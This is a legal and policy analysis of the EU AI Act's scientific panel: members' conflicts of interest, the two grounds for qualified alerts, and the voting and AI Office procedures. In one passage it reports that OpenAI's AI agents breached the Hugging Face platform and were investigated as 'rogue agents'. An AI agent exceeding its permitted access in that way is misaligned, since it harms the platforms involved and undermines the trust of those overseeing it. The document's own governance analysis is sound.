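A former employee of an AI company can join the panel and may be especially useful to it, because few outsiders know how these companies make decisions. They must declare the job if it ended within the past five years. A member who buys shares in a listed company such as Alphabet on a stock exchange signs nothing with the company, so even a large holding probably falls outside the ban in Article 10(2) and only has to be declared. Equity that a private company gave to its staff usually comes with an agreement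 that restricts its sale. This agreement is a contract with a provider, and it could plainly affect independence, since the holder gains if the company prospers. As worded, Article 10(2) may therefore exclude an engineer with a modest block of restricted shares but admit an investor with ten times as much in listed shares. The Commission can and should correct this through its discretion over declared interests, because both have the same financial motive.

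Some former employees may also have promised not to criticise the company. Such a non-disparagement clause would affect a member's judgement, since a qualified alert is in effect a reasoned criticism of a company's product. A simple duty to protect trade secrets need not have that effect.

When a professor's laboratory has a company grant, the contract is normally between the company and the university. The ban covers that contract only if the professor has personally taken on duties to the company. The grant still belongs on the declaration, which broadly covers support to "the research entity to which you belong". Readers could identify the grants likely to matter if this phrase means the laboratory, but would learn very little if it means the whole university, because nearly every member from a large one would have to answer yes. A current grant that the company might not renew is a stronger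 reason for restrictions than one that ended four years ago, though both belong on the form.

Donors can also link experts to the companies, though less directly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, began as a foundation to manage the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has ties to Anthropic, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that it also funds Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's AI agents breached the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The foundation's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

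A researcher with such a grant has no contract with a provider. The grant probably belongs on the declaration, because the form covers support from non-profit bodies with an interest in the panel's field. But the researcher does not have to state what the donor owns, so a reader would see the foundation's name and have to find out separately whether the people behind it hold shares in an AI company. It is also unclear which way the grant would influence the researcher. A foundation that worries about AI may prefer grantees who find models dangerous, while new donations to it depend on the companies doing well. On its own, the grant is a weak reason to keep a researcher away from a task.

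A university or research institute may also build models. If it places one on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge, it is a provider and its professors are a provider's employees. A purely academic release may fall outside the definition, because placing a product on the market presupposes some commercial activity, but the boundary is not sharp. Under the flat ban these professors could not serve, and it is hard to see how the Commission could have filled most of the panel from universities if it had applied the ban strictly. If the added clause limits the ban, the answer can depend on the task. A professor's post would matter little in a discussion of an American company's cyber risk, but it would matter a great deal if the panel had to advise on whether the institute's own model, or a close competitor's, belonged in the systemic-risk class.

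### Eliminating conflicts or managing them

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, argued for a much stricter approach in September 2024, more than five months before the Commission adopted the panel's rules. Its letter, ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), builds the case in steps:

1. The Act admits only experts who can demonstrate independence from any provider, and Article 68 also requires impartiality and objectivity.
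2. The panel will influence enforcement and the classification of systemic risks, and may examine providers' documents.
3. Providers will be able to overturn decisions in court if the panel is not objectively impartial, as happened in the pharmaceutical case *D&A Pharma* in March 2024, so the Commission must avoid even the appearance of a conflict.
4. AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics in order to influence enforcers indirectly.
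5. In such an environment nobody can manage conflicts. ICCL quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace-safety agency, who wrote that a conflict "must be eliminated".
6. The Commission and the member states fund the best academics, so the Commission can find enough experts who have no conflicts.

The Commission should therefore keep anyone with a conflict of interest off the panel. ICCL suggested that if this left too few people, the Commission could consider the excluded experts for the advisory forum.

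The argument's weakest point is the supply of neutral experts. The letter itself quotes Jonathan Kanter, then a senior US antitrust official, who said that conflicts had become so common that truly neutral academic experts were increasingly rare. If he was right, it would be hard to find 60 of them in frontier AI, with a seat for nearly every European country. Public funding does not guarantee neutrality, since a professor can have an EU grant and a Google grant at the same time.

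ICCL also asks for more than the Act does. Article 68(4), in *AI Act Documents*, requires the AI Office to set up procedures to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest". The word "prevent" gives ICCL some support, but the word "manage" shows that legislators evidently expected some conflicts to remain. ICCL's conclusion depends on declarations and abstentions failing to contain the effects of company funding, and this is not established even if companies fund academics widely.

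Zenner gave the opposite answer in October 2025, while the Commission was choosing the members. He wrote that the best people in AI often have contact with industry through research grants, contracts for adversarial testing or policy work. He saw no problem in this if the panel included "a decent number" of experts without such ties and was impartial as a group.

There is a technical reason to think expertise and contact with AI companies go together. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that many depend on the company's own procedures. Testers who see only the finished model would miss these risks. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because embedded evaluation is part of its work, but the reasoning is sound.

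The Act limits Zenner's answer by requiring each member to be independent, so a balanced group cannot make up for one member who breaks the rule. Balance can help only with lesser interests, such as past jobs or grants to a laboratory. Even then, it works better in a vote of 60 members than in the small teams that do the panel's detailed work, normally a rapporteur and two contributors. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal for the United Nations' AI panel, would have allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group, a cap that would exclude nobody from a team of three.

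A better compromise is to apply ICCL's rule to individual tasks. Members with a current tie to a company would take no part in work on that company's models, but could still help with methods or other companies. The Implementing Regulation lets the panel hold hearings with stakeholders and requires the conclusions to be public, so the panel can still learn from these members and from experts who could not join at all. An evaluator could give evidence at a hearing and leave the judgement to others. The drawback is that each abstention makes it harder to reach the majority needed for an alert.

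### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

The United Nations has its own 40-member scientific panel on AI, whose independence became the subject of a public dispute in 2026. The panel's preliminary report named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report did not disclose the amounts or conditions of the funding and contained no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture, but complained that the public had to take the panel's independence on trust.

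In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on an investigation by Byline Times, a British news outlet. The investigation found that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose technology the panel assesses. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response.

The EU panel is better protected on the point that Tucker and colleagues raised first, because the Commission must publish a declaration for every member. It is less well protected against what Byline Times reported, because a member with a grant from a donor who had invested in Anthropic would at most have to name the donor, and journalists would have to discover the investment themselves. Adding a question about funders' known holdings in AI providers to the form would close much of this gap.

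Tucker and colleagues also wanted the UN panel to have a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must withdraw. They wanted the panel's scientific work clearly separated from its secretariat, which belongs to a UN office with its own policy aims. The EU panel has rules on withdrawal but no standing committee and no such separation. The AI Office helps run the secretariat that judges members' conflicts of interest, and it also receives the members' alerts and decides what to do about them.

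## The two grounds for a qualified alert

Article 90(1) of the AI Act allows the scientific panel to send a qualified alert on either of two grounds. In the text that the European Commission publishes online, the panel must have "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model

- (a) "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or
- (b) "meets the conditions referred to in Article 51", which determine whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

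Ground (a) concerns a danger, and ground (b) concerns a model's legal status. Panel members could rely on (a) if they find that a model helps amateurs break into hospital networks. If they think a company has trained one of the world's most capable models without telling the Commission, they could rely on (b), even if they can't name a particular harm. One alert can rely on both grounds. The panel never has to send an alert, because Article 90 uses the word "may". Recital 163 uses the stronger word "should" for both grounds in the European Commission's online text, but it is not binding.

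### "Reason to suspect"

The Act does not define this standard of proof. It contains several similar phrases, some of which the legislators added in July 2026.

| Provision | Who must meet the standard | Standard | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 90(1) | scientific panel | "reason to suspect" | an alert about a model |
| Article 75(2a) | national market surveillance authority | "well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" | a request that the AI Office assess a breach involving an AI system |
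| Article 75a(2) | AI Office | "reasonable grounds to suspect" | an investigation into an AI system |
| Article 93(1)(b) | Commission | "serious and substantiated concern", after an evaluation | a request that a provider reduce a model's risks |

On wording alone, the panel's standard is the lowest of the four, but the drafters were not consistent. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, Article 75a also lets a national authority send the AI Office a request on "reason to suspect", although Article 75(2a) requires more for what seems to be the same request.

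The purpose of an alert is a better argument for a low standard. After an alert, the Commission may assess the matter by demanding documents and access to the model, which the panel cannot do itself. If the panel had to prove its case first, it would need evidence that often only these powers can produce. The European Commission's *Article 93* sets a higher standard because it applies after an evaluation, when the Commission is about to ask a company to change its product. An alert can therefore be justified even if the evaluation later finds nothing wrong.

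An alert must be "duly reasoned", so a hunch is not enough. An anonymous post claiming that a model had helped to design a toxin would probably not meet that requirement. If two panel members reproduced the model's answers and a toxicologist confirmed that the answers were useful, the panel would have a reason that others could check.

The main protection against weak alerts is the requirement for a majority vote, which the European Commission justifies in recital 10 of the Implementing Regulation by the effects an alert may have on the provider. The panel can also correct, modify or withdraw an alert after sending it, which suggests that the drafters expected some of the facts to change.

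The risk that the panel suspects under ground (a) is itself a matter of probability. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Members might think there is a one-in-three chance that a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a pathogen, and that few people would try it. They could still have reason to suspect a serious risk, because the harm would be so great.

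### "Concrete" and "identifiable"

The Act does not define "concrete" or "identifiable". "Concrete" most naturally means that the alert must describe a particular model and a plausible way in which it leads to harm. This excludes a general fear that models are becoming too capable, or a scenario that depends on abilities nobody has observed. "Identifiable" adds that the panel must be able to say what the risk is and trace it to the model. A rise in online fraud across Europe would not be enough if the panel could not connect it to a particular model. The harm need not have happened yet, since the definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects.

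The words "concrete" and "identifiable" in ground (a) fit awkwardly with systemic risk. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act uses systemic risk as a proxy for uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do, not as a rigorous or quantifiable category. If so, the risks that most worried the legislators are among the hardest to describe concretely. Ground (b) partly solves this problem because the panel can point to a model's capabilities or reach without predicting a specific harm.

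Article 90 also refers to "a" model, in the singular. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) distinguishes failures of one widely used model from synchronised failures of several. It also describes risks that arise when companies build models into large platforms, or when governments and banks depend on them. Ground (a) best fits risks from a single model. If trading agents built on four companies' models could together cause a market crash, the panel might have to send four alerts, each about a model that looked fairly safe by itself.

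### "At Union level" and systemic risk

The phrase "at Union level" has no definition either. The Act's nearest numerical test is for a "widespread infringement", which can mean an unlawful act that harms people in at least two member states besides the one where it began, or the same unlawful practice in at least three. That test concerns breaches of law, so it is only a rough guide to risks. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice only in Maltese would probably not pose a risk at Union level, but an attack on one country's power grid might if the blackout could spread to its neighbours.

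It is less clear whether the risk must also be systemic in the Act's sense. Article 90 is titled "Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel", and the European Commission's (2025) call for experts describes the task as warning of "possible systemic risks at Union level". Under *Article 92* (European Commission), the AI Office may evaluate a model after a ground (a) alert to investigate systemic risks, but only if the model is one "with systemic risk". However, Article 90(1)(a) and recital 163 leave out the word "systemic", and the Act defines "risk" and "systemic risk" separately.

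The question matters because a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, those of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues give three possible meanings of "specific":

- Only the most advanced models pose this kind of risk. This would exclude a great deal, because older models can also support cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns.
- The most advanced models pose a significantly higher level of the risk than weaker ones do.
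- The most advanced models have the capability behind the risk, even if weaker models have it too. This could cover invented facts and large-scale discrimination.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the test of a higher level prevails, partly because Article 51 links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute. If so, the panel needs to compare the model with less advanced ones. Suppose a model completes 60% of the steps in a simulated cyberattack. If a much weaker model completes 55%, the risk is hardly specific to advanced capabilities, but if the weaker model completes 10%, the panel has a good case. The comparison also goes out of date, so an ageing model can drop out of the definition while remaining just as dangerous, which Hacker and colleagues call a "moving target problem".

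If ground (a) covers any risk at Union level, the panel could also warn about harm that older models cause. The AI Office could not use its power to investigate systemic risks on a model that is not classified as having systemic risk, but it could evaluate whether the provider was meeting its legal obligations. The Commission could also ask the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, since Article 93(1)(c) does not mention systemic risk.

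The narrower reading has more support in the text, mainly because Article 92 links this ground to systemic risk. Until a court decides, the panel would be wise to address each part of the systemic-risk definition in its alerts.

### Suspecting that a model belongs in the class

Ground (b) is partly circular. Article 51 puts a model in the class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Read literally, this means a model cannot meet the equivalence condition until the Commission has decided that it does, so the panel could never suspect before then that a model meets it.

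The recitals point to a more sensible reading. Under recital 163, the panel need only suspect that a model meets the criteria that "would lead to" classification. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* refers to models that "should possibly be classified" and says the Commission should be able to act when the relevant facts were previously unknown or the provider failed to report them. An alert on ground (b) is useful in both situations, but it adds nothing if the model is already in the class.

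Hacker and colleagues argued in an early draft of their paper that, to be classified, a model must have high-impact capabilities and also present systemic risk. On that reading, the panel would need evidence of a harm under ground (b) as well. This is hard to accept because the Act places a model in the class if it meets "any" of the Article 51 conditions.

### What an alert must contain

Article 90(3) requires the panel to give its reasons and to include at least:

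- the point of contact of the provider of the model "with systemic risk concerned";
- a description of the relevant facts and the reasons for the alert;
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including, where appropriate, information it gathered on its own initiative.

The words "with systemic risk" cause a problem for ground (b), where the alert is about whether the model belongs in that class. If the panel could send alerts only about models already in the class, ground (b) would have no purpose.

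The extra words in Article 90 are probably the result of careless drafting. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has an almost identical list for requests between national regulators. According to Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, such a request must give the point of contact of the provider "concerned", the facts and reasons, and other relevant information. The AI Act's list for complaints, on ai-act-law.eu, also requires the contact point of the provider of the model "concerned", without mentioning systemic risk. The extra words should therefore not prevent an alert about an unclassified model. They are also weak evidence that ground (a) covers only models in the class, because the same list applies to both grounds.

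The panel does not have to identify a breach of the law, propose a measure or state how confident it is. A rough probability would still help the AI Office, because "reason to suspect" could mean anything from a small but real possibility to near certainty.

### Other signals that reach the AI Office

| Signal | Who sends it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | provider | its own model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities |
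| Serious-incident report | provider | harm that has already occurred |
| Downstream complaint | company with an AI system built on the model | a breach of the provider's duties |
| Whistleblower's report | person with a professional connection to a provider | harmful practices or other violations |
| Ordinary advice | panel members | any question within the panel's tasks |
| Qualified alert | majority of the panel | a suspected risk or systemic-risk status |

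Providers must notify the Commission without delay when a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities. The Commission therefore relies at first on providers to report their own models, and an alert is a backup when a provider fails to do so.

Providers also send incident reports, but only after something has gone wrong, whereas the panel can send an alert before anyone is hurt. The Act's definition of a serious incident, written for AI systems, includes deaths, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission when a high-risk AI system causes a serious incident, so the AI Office may hold evidence of real harm that panel members have not seen.

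A downstream provider, which builds a model into its own AI system, can complain that the model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to identify themselves and explain why they qualify. The channel covers only providers that have placed their models on the EU market. Ordinary users have a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it accepts complaints only about AI systems and excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A user or an academic who thinks a model is dangerous therefore has no dedicated complaint form, but could write to a panel member, because members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative.

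Whistleblowers can report to the AI Office anonymously. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the Office's whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models or of systems that the Office supervises. These people may know about hidden test results that no outside expert could find, but nothing in Article 90 requires the Office to share their reports with the panel.

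An alert also differs from a complaint in that it does not require a breach of the law. A company may have tested its model properly and met all its duties before an outside researcher finds a way around the model's safeguards. The panel could still send an alert if the discovery created a concrete risk.

The panel's ordinary advice can cover the same subjects as an alert, including whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel needs no suspicion to give advice, and the Implementing Regulation does not require a majority of all members to support it. The Commission must normally publish the panel's opinions, unless this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the Union's strategic interests. Since the Commission can classify a model on its own initiative, persuasive advice could lead to the same result as an alert. The panel has more reason to use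 an alert when the AI Office has not asked the question or has not acted on earlier advice, because an alert requires the Office to evaluate the matter.

### An open-weight model from outside the EU

This case and the two that follow are invented. A laboratory outside the EU trains a large model and posts its weights on an American website, where anyone can download them for free. It offers no service in Europe and has not notified anyone. Thousands of people in the EU download the model, and several European start-ups build products on it.

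Ground (b) fits best. Members can run the model themselves, compare its benchmark scores with those of the leading models, and estimate its training compute. A common rule of thumb is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the Act's threshold of 10^25. If the laboratory keeps the number of tokens secret, a careful estimate should be enough for "reason to suspect".

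Ground (a) also requires evidence of a specific danger. For example, someone might have removed the model's safety training and produced a version that writes effective attack software, which weaker open models could not do. Download figures from several member states would help show a risk at Union level.

The main doubt is whether the laboratory has placed the model on the EU market. The Act requires the model to be supplied on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", though the supply can be free of charge. A company that gives away a model to attract paying customers probably meets this test, but a group of hobbyists may not. It is also debatable whether posting files on an American website counts as supplying them in the EU. Article 90(1) does not expressly require a model to be on the market, but under the Act's definition, a developer becomes a provider only by placing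 its model there. Without a provider, the panel would have no contact point to give, and the AI Office would have nobody to ask for changes. The alert should therefore include any evidence of commercial activity, such as paid support or European customers.

### A chatbot that may shift political opinions

A chatbot has 40 million users in the EU. Researchers suspect that its answers gradually move people towards one group of political parties. The provider denies this, and no single answer looks like propaganda.

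Ground (a) fits because Recital 110 lists negative effects on democratic processes as an example of systemic risk. Ground (b) would probably add nothing, since the model behind such a popular chatbot is likely to be classified as posing systemic risk already.

The best evidence would be a randomised experiment in which some people use the chatbot for several weeks, others use a different model, and researchers measure both groups' opinions before and after. A difference of one percentage point would be hard to detect without thousands of participants, but across 40 million users it would represent 400,000 people. Members would also need to repeat the test in several languages and include a weaker model to see whether the effect grows with capability. A collection of slanted answers would show that the chatbot was biased, but not that it had changed anyone's mind.

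Several parts of the wording are doubtful:

- Slow changes in opinion have many causes, so the risk may not be "identifiable" without an experiment.
- A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market. Hacker and colleagues reject a purely economic reading and argue that fundamental rights are part of the legal framework of that market. On the narrower reading, a change in votes might not count.
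- The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, voluntary guidance on how providers can meet their duties, lists "harmful manipulation" among four risks that providers of systemic-risk models must always assess. The early draft by Hacker and colleagues describes this as strategic distortion of people's behaviour, which may not cover an accidental bias. The Code also requires providers to look for other risks to society, so an accidental effect could still qualify.
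- The cause may be the chatbot's hidden instructions and not the model. Carey argues that the Act's distinction between models and systems creates a regulatory blind spot. Members should therefore test the model without those instructions as well.

The AI Office might also prefer to use the Digital Services Act if the chatbot is part of a very large online platform or search engine. That law already covers risks to elections and civic debate. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the Act's corresponding duties are presumed to be met in such cases, unless a significant systemic risk emerges that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

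### A small model with a jump in biological capability

A start-up releases an update to a small general-purpose model. The model took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the amount that triggers the presumption. Its score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology rises from 20% to 70%, close to the best models' scores.

The panel should use both grounds. Help with making biological weapons is a concrete danger under ground (a) and one of the Code's four risks. Under ground (b), the panel could argue that the model has high-impact capabilities despite its size, because the compute figure creates a presumption and is not a minimum.

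Members would first have to rule out a false alarm. The start-up may have trained the model on the test questions, so members should write new ones and ask virologists to grade the answers. An uplift study with novices would provide stronger evidence but might take months. Because the harm could be severe, a large gain on the new questions should be enough for an alert, and the AI Office could then investigate further.

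The definition of high-impact capabilities does not say whether a model must match the most advanced models in general or in only one field. If one field is enough, the virology score supports ground (b), but if the comparison covers overall ability, a small model will probably not qualify. Ground (a) raises a similar difficulty if the risk must be systemic, because a systemic risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". One attacker using one copy of a model does not obviously fit this description, even if the resulting epidemic would reach every EU country. The risk fits the description better if other companies are building the model into their products.

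Both grounds also require a general-purpose model. If the start-up had released a tool that could only design proteins, the panel could not send a qualified alert about it, however dangerous the tool was.

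## How an alert is adopted and what the AI Office must do with it

The alert process begins when a panel member suspects a problem and ends when the AI Office acts on the alert or closes it. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation governs the steps in between.

| Step | Rule | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Members may decide at any time to prepare an alert on their own initiative | 7(2) |
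| Evidence | The chair may ask for a hearing with stakeholders if at least three members request it | 7(5) |
| Vote | A simple majority of all members must approve the alert, which means 31 of 60 | 18(1) |
| Sending | The alert goes to the AI Office through a secure interface | 18(3) |
| Evaluation | The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert and may ask for more information | 19(2) |
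| Outcome | The AI Office launches measures or closes the alert | 19(1) |
| Notice | The AI Office informs the AI Board before it launches measures | 19(3) |
| Follow-up | The secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures | 19(4) |

### From a suspicion to a vote

The Implementing Regulation does not specify how many members it takes to start work on an alert, so presumably one is enough. It also sets no deadline for the draft.

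Three members can request a hearing but cannot force one, because the chair "may", but need not, pass the request to the secretariat. The secretariat must publish who took part and what they concluded, so a hearing about a named model would warn its provider that the panel was looking at it. Hearings are therefore better suited to general questions, such as how to measure a model's hacking ability. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) recommended that the panel consult civil society, academia and industry before every alert. The Commission left consultation optional, which is sensible when a danger is urgent.

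After the vote, the alert and its supporting evidence are sent to the AI Office through the secure interface. The Implementing Regulation does not specify whether the panel also needs a majority to withdraw an alert.

### The two-week limit

The two weeks run from the day the AI Office receives a complete alert. If the Office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the answer arrives, and then a new two-week period begins. The Office can ask at any time before its decision, as many times as it wants.

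In this invented example, the panel sends an alert about a model that writes effective attack software.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Deadline for the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The AI Office receives the alert | 15 February |
| 12 February | The Office asks for the full test logs | none until the panel answers |
| 26 February | The panel supplies the logs | 12 March |
| 10 March | The Office asks how a weaker model scored on the same test | none until the panel answers |
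| 17 March | The panel supplies the scores | 31 March |
| 31 March | The Office launches measures or closes the alert | |

The process in the example takes 58 days. The panel spends 21 of them preparing its answers, and the AI Office has the other 37, although it never misses a deadline. Both questions are reasonable, and the members could have avoided them by attaching the logs and the comparison to the alert. But an official could also ask a question on the thirteenth day to get more time.

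Article 19(2) allows the AI Office to seek information from "the requesting member" to "substantiate the request", but an alert has no requesting member because it comes from a majority of the panel. Nearly the same words appear in the rules on the panel's requests for information about a model, where one rapporteur makes the request. For an alert, the member who led the drafting can presumably answer, since otherwise every reply might need another 31 votes.

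ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) objected that the draft Implementing Regulation set no time limit for the AI Office to process the panel's requests. The final text sets a two-week limit for information requests and for alerts, but it attaches no consequence to a missed deadline and gives the panel no way to appeal.

### Measures or closure

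The AI Office must evaluate every alert and decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, which range from demanding documents to requesting that the provider take the model off the market. Two weeks should be enough to decide whether to investigate further, but is rarely enough to establish how dangerous a model is.

If the Office launches none of these measures, it must close the alert. It cannot formally keep an alert open while it waits for better evidence. The measures in those three articles do not include designation, the decision that puts a model in the systemic-risk class, so the choice between launching a measure and closing the alert is not well suited to alerts about a model's legal status.

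Article 90 leaves the decision to act with the European Commission, for good reasons. The AI Office may already be investigating the same model, or may know something that refutes the panel's suspicion. It also has to defend any measure that the provider challenges. If every alert obliged the Office to open an investigation, a majority of the panel could decide how the Office's staff spent their time.

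The lack of any duty to explain why an alert was closed is harder to justify. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information about a model or a national authority's request for help. Article 19 has no such rule for closing an alert, which is at least as serious a decision. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed a draft rule that would let companies that complain about a model express their views before the Commission closed proceedings, but the panel has no corresponding right.

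The AI Board may not hear about a closed alert either, because the Office is required to inform the Board only when measures are to follow. However, the Office must report regularly to the Board on the panel's information requests and its decisions on them.

If the Office does act, the three members who advise on the measures need not have drafted the alert or even voted for it. Separate rules govern any evaluation of the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules took effect on 10 August 2026 and cover access to models, the selection of independent experts and the provider's chance to comment on preliminary findings. The draft rules also let the Commission order interim measures against a serious risk, including keeping a model off the market. Uuk wanted the text to confirm that such orders could apply to models already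 on sale. This would matter for alerts because outside experts usually find it easiest to test a model after its release.

### The case for and against 31 votes

The Commission's draft set a higher threshold, a "qualified majority" of the members. If that meant two-thirds, an alert would have needed 40 votes. The draft was open for comment from 18 October to 15 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened public consultation on European Commission draft act*. The Future of Life Institute asked for a simple majority, and the final text has one. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reported that the Commission had also made significant changes on conflicts of interest and transparency.

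The main argument for requiring a majority is that an alert can harm a company. It may lead to demands for documents and an evaluation within weeks, and if news of it leaked, customers might leave before anyone knew whether the suspicion was correct. A majority vote protects providers against a member with a grudge or a faulty benchmark. It also protects the AI Office, which would otherwise face a new two-week deadline whenever one of 60 members sent an alert alone.

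The Future of Life Institute argued that a qualified majority was unnecessary because an alert does not automatically lead to designation. It expected a simple majority to cause fewer deadlocks and allow faster warnings. Its reasoning is also relevant to the threshold the Commission adopted, since an alert by itself only obliges the AI Office to evaluate the matter. The harm to a provider depends partly on whether the alert is made public. If alerts stay confidential, most of the immediate burden on an innocent company is answering questions, which makes a high threshold harder to defend.

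The 31 votes are also harder to reach than the term "simple majority" suggests, because members count against an alert if they are travelling, don't open the email or abstain over a conflict of interest. If 45 members take part, an alert needs 69% of their votes, and if 40 take part, it needs 78%. Most members have full-time jobs elsewhere, so participation may well be low, especially in August or when a case needs a decision within days.

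The confidentiality rules add to the difficulty. When the AI Office obtains documents from a provider for the panel, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see them. If an alert rested on such documents, at least 28 of the 31 votes would have to come from members who had not read the main evidence. Those members would have to trust three colleagues, and a cautious member might reasonably decline.

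Members also have different areas of expertise. If 12 members specialised in biological risks and all of them thought a model was dangerous, they would still need 19 votes from people who work on other subjects. Having to persuade non-specialists is a useful test of an argument, but it takes time, and a specialist's well-founded worry can depend on details that others can't judge.

*Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) requires the EU's food-safety panels, which also act by a majority of their members, to record minority opinions. The Implementing Regulation has no equivalent requirement. If 28 members voted for an alert and it failed, no one would have to send their reasons to the AI Office. Those members could write to the Office informally or raise the subject in ordinary advice, but neither would start the two-week period.

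It is fair to require a majority for a warning that carries the authority of the whole panel, but a proposal with 30 of 60 votes has no formal effect. The Commission already lets one-third of the members, 20 people, authorise a request for a provider's documents. The panel could use the same threshold for a minority note, which the AI Office would have to receive but would not have to answer within two weeks. Creating that duty would probably require amending the Implementing Regulation, but the panel's rules of procedure could at least ensure that someone records and forwards the note.

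### Unpaid alerts and a secretariat inside the Commission

The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so they are not paid for an alert they start on their own initiative. Within the available budget, they can still claim travel expenses and, if the secretariat agrees, subsistence expenses. But Article 9 does not cover the cost of running a model through thousands of tests.

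The Office could in principle pay for an alert by asking the panel to prepare one, because the Act lists alerts among the panel's tasks. But if the Office already suspects a problem, it can investigate without an alert. The alerts that would contain new information are mostly those it did not request, and members must prepare these without pay. This is easier for members whose employers provide paid time and computing power, as a university laboratory or a testing organisation might, than for a lawyer or social scientist who notices a different kind of risk but may have neither.

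The rule exists because the budget would be hard to control if members could choose their own tasks and bill the Commission for them. Paying the drafters only after a majority had adopted their alert would avoid most of this problem, since an alert would need the support of 31 members before anyone was paid for it. This would also give the drafters a small financial interest in winning the vote, but a fixed, modest fee should limit that.

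The secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run, is another weak point. It organises hearings, publishes the panel's documents and manages conflicts of interest, which can affect who votes on an alert. The panel also adopts its rules of procedure "on a proposal by and in agreement with the Secretariat". The AI Office therefore has a say in, and apparently a veto over, the voting rules for alerts addressed to it.

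The secretariat cannot block an alert, because neither Article 7 nor Article 18 requires its consent. It is more likely to influence an alert through delays and through how much practical help it gives the drafters. That would matter most when an alert implied that the AI Office had overlooked something. Commission staff may attend the food-safety panels' meetings, but the European Parliament and Council barred them from seeking to influence the discussions. Adding a similar prohibition to the scientific panel's rules of procedure would be an easy improvement.

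### The rules of procedure

Article 8 requires the panel to adopt rules of procedure by a simple majority of its members, and the Commission must publish them. The rules must cover how the panel carries out its tasks and how members vote, "including through silence procedure". Article 18 also allows the panel to include more specific procedures for alerts in these rules.

The European Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, does not include any such rules, though it links to the members' declarations. The Commission's account of the panel's 23 November meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, does not mention them either. The panel may have adopted rules that the Commission has yet to post, or it may still be working on them. Among the other advisory bodies, the advisory forum adopted its rules on 16 November and the AI Board endorsed new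 ones two days later, as Uuk reported.

The rules on silent voting could decide whether an alert passes. In a silence procedure, a proposal normally passes unless someone objects before a deadline. Suppose the chair circulates an alert, 24 members reply in favour and the other 36 do not respond. The alert passes without opposition if silence counts as consent, but falls seven votes short if only active votes count.

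A silence procedure would be poorly suited to alerts in any case. Article 18 requires "a decision by at least a simple majority of the members", and a provider could argue that silence from 36 members is not a decision. A single objection usually ends the procedure, so it would also fail whenever the panel disagreed. A written vote with a deadline of a few days would be nearly as fast and would leave a clear count. The panel can hold one without waiting for special rules on alerts, which Article 18 makes optional.

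### Whether the public would hear of an alert

Article 12 requires the secretariat to publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", with exceptions for sensitive information, but does not mention alerts. One could argue that an alert is a kind of opinion, because the panel states a reasoned view in carrying out one of its tasks, and that the article's general duty of transparency supports publishing alerts.

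However, the draft listed "recommendations, opinions, or qualified alerts" as separate kinds of document, as the Actuarial Association of Europe noted in its comments (AAE, 2024). The Future of Life Institute then asked the Commission to add alerts to the list of published documents, without details that would identify the model or its provider. The final list does not include alerts. The Commission therefore probably has no duty to publish them, though nothing in Article 12 forbids it.

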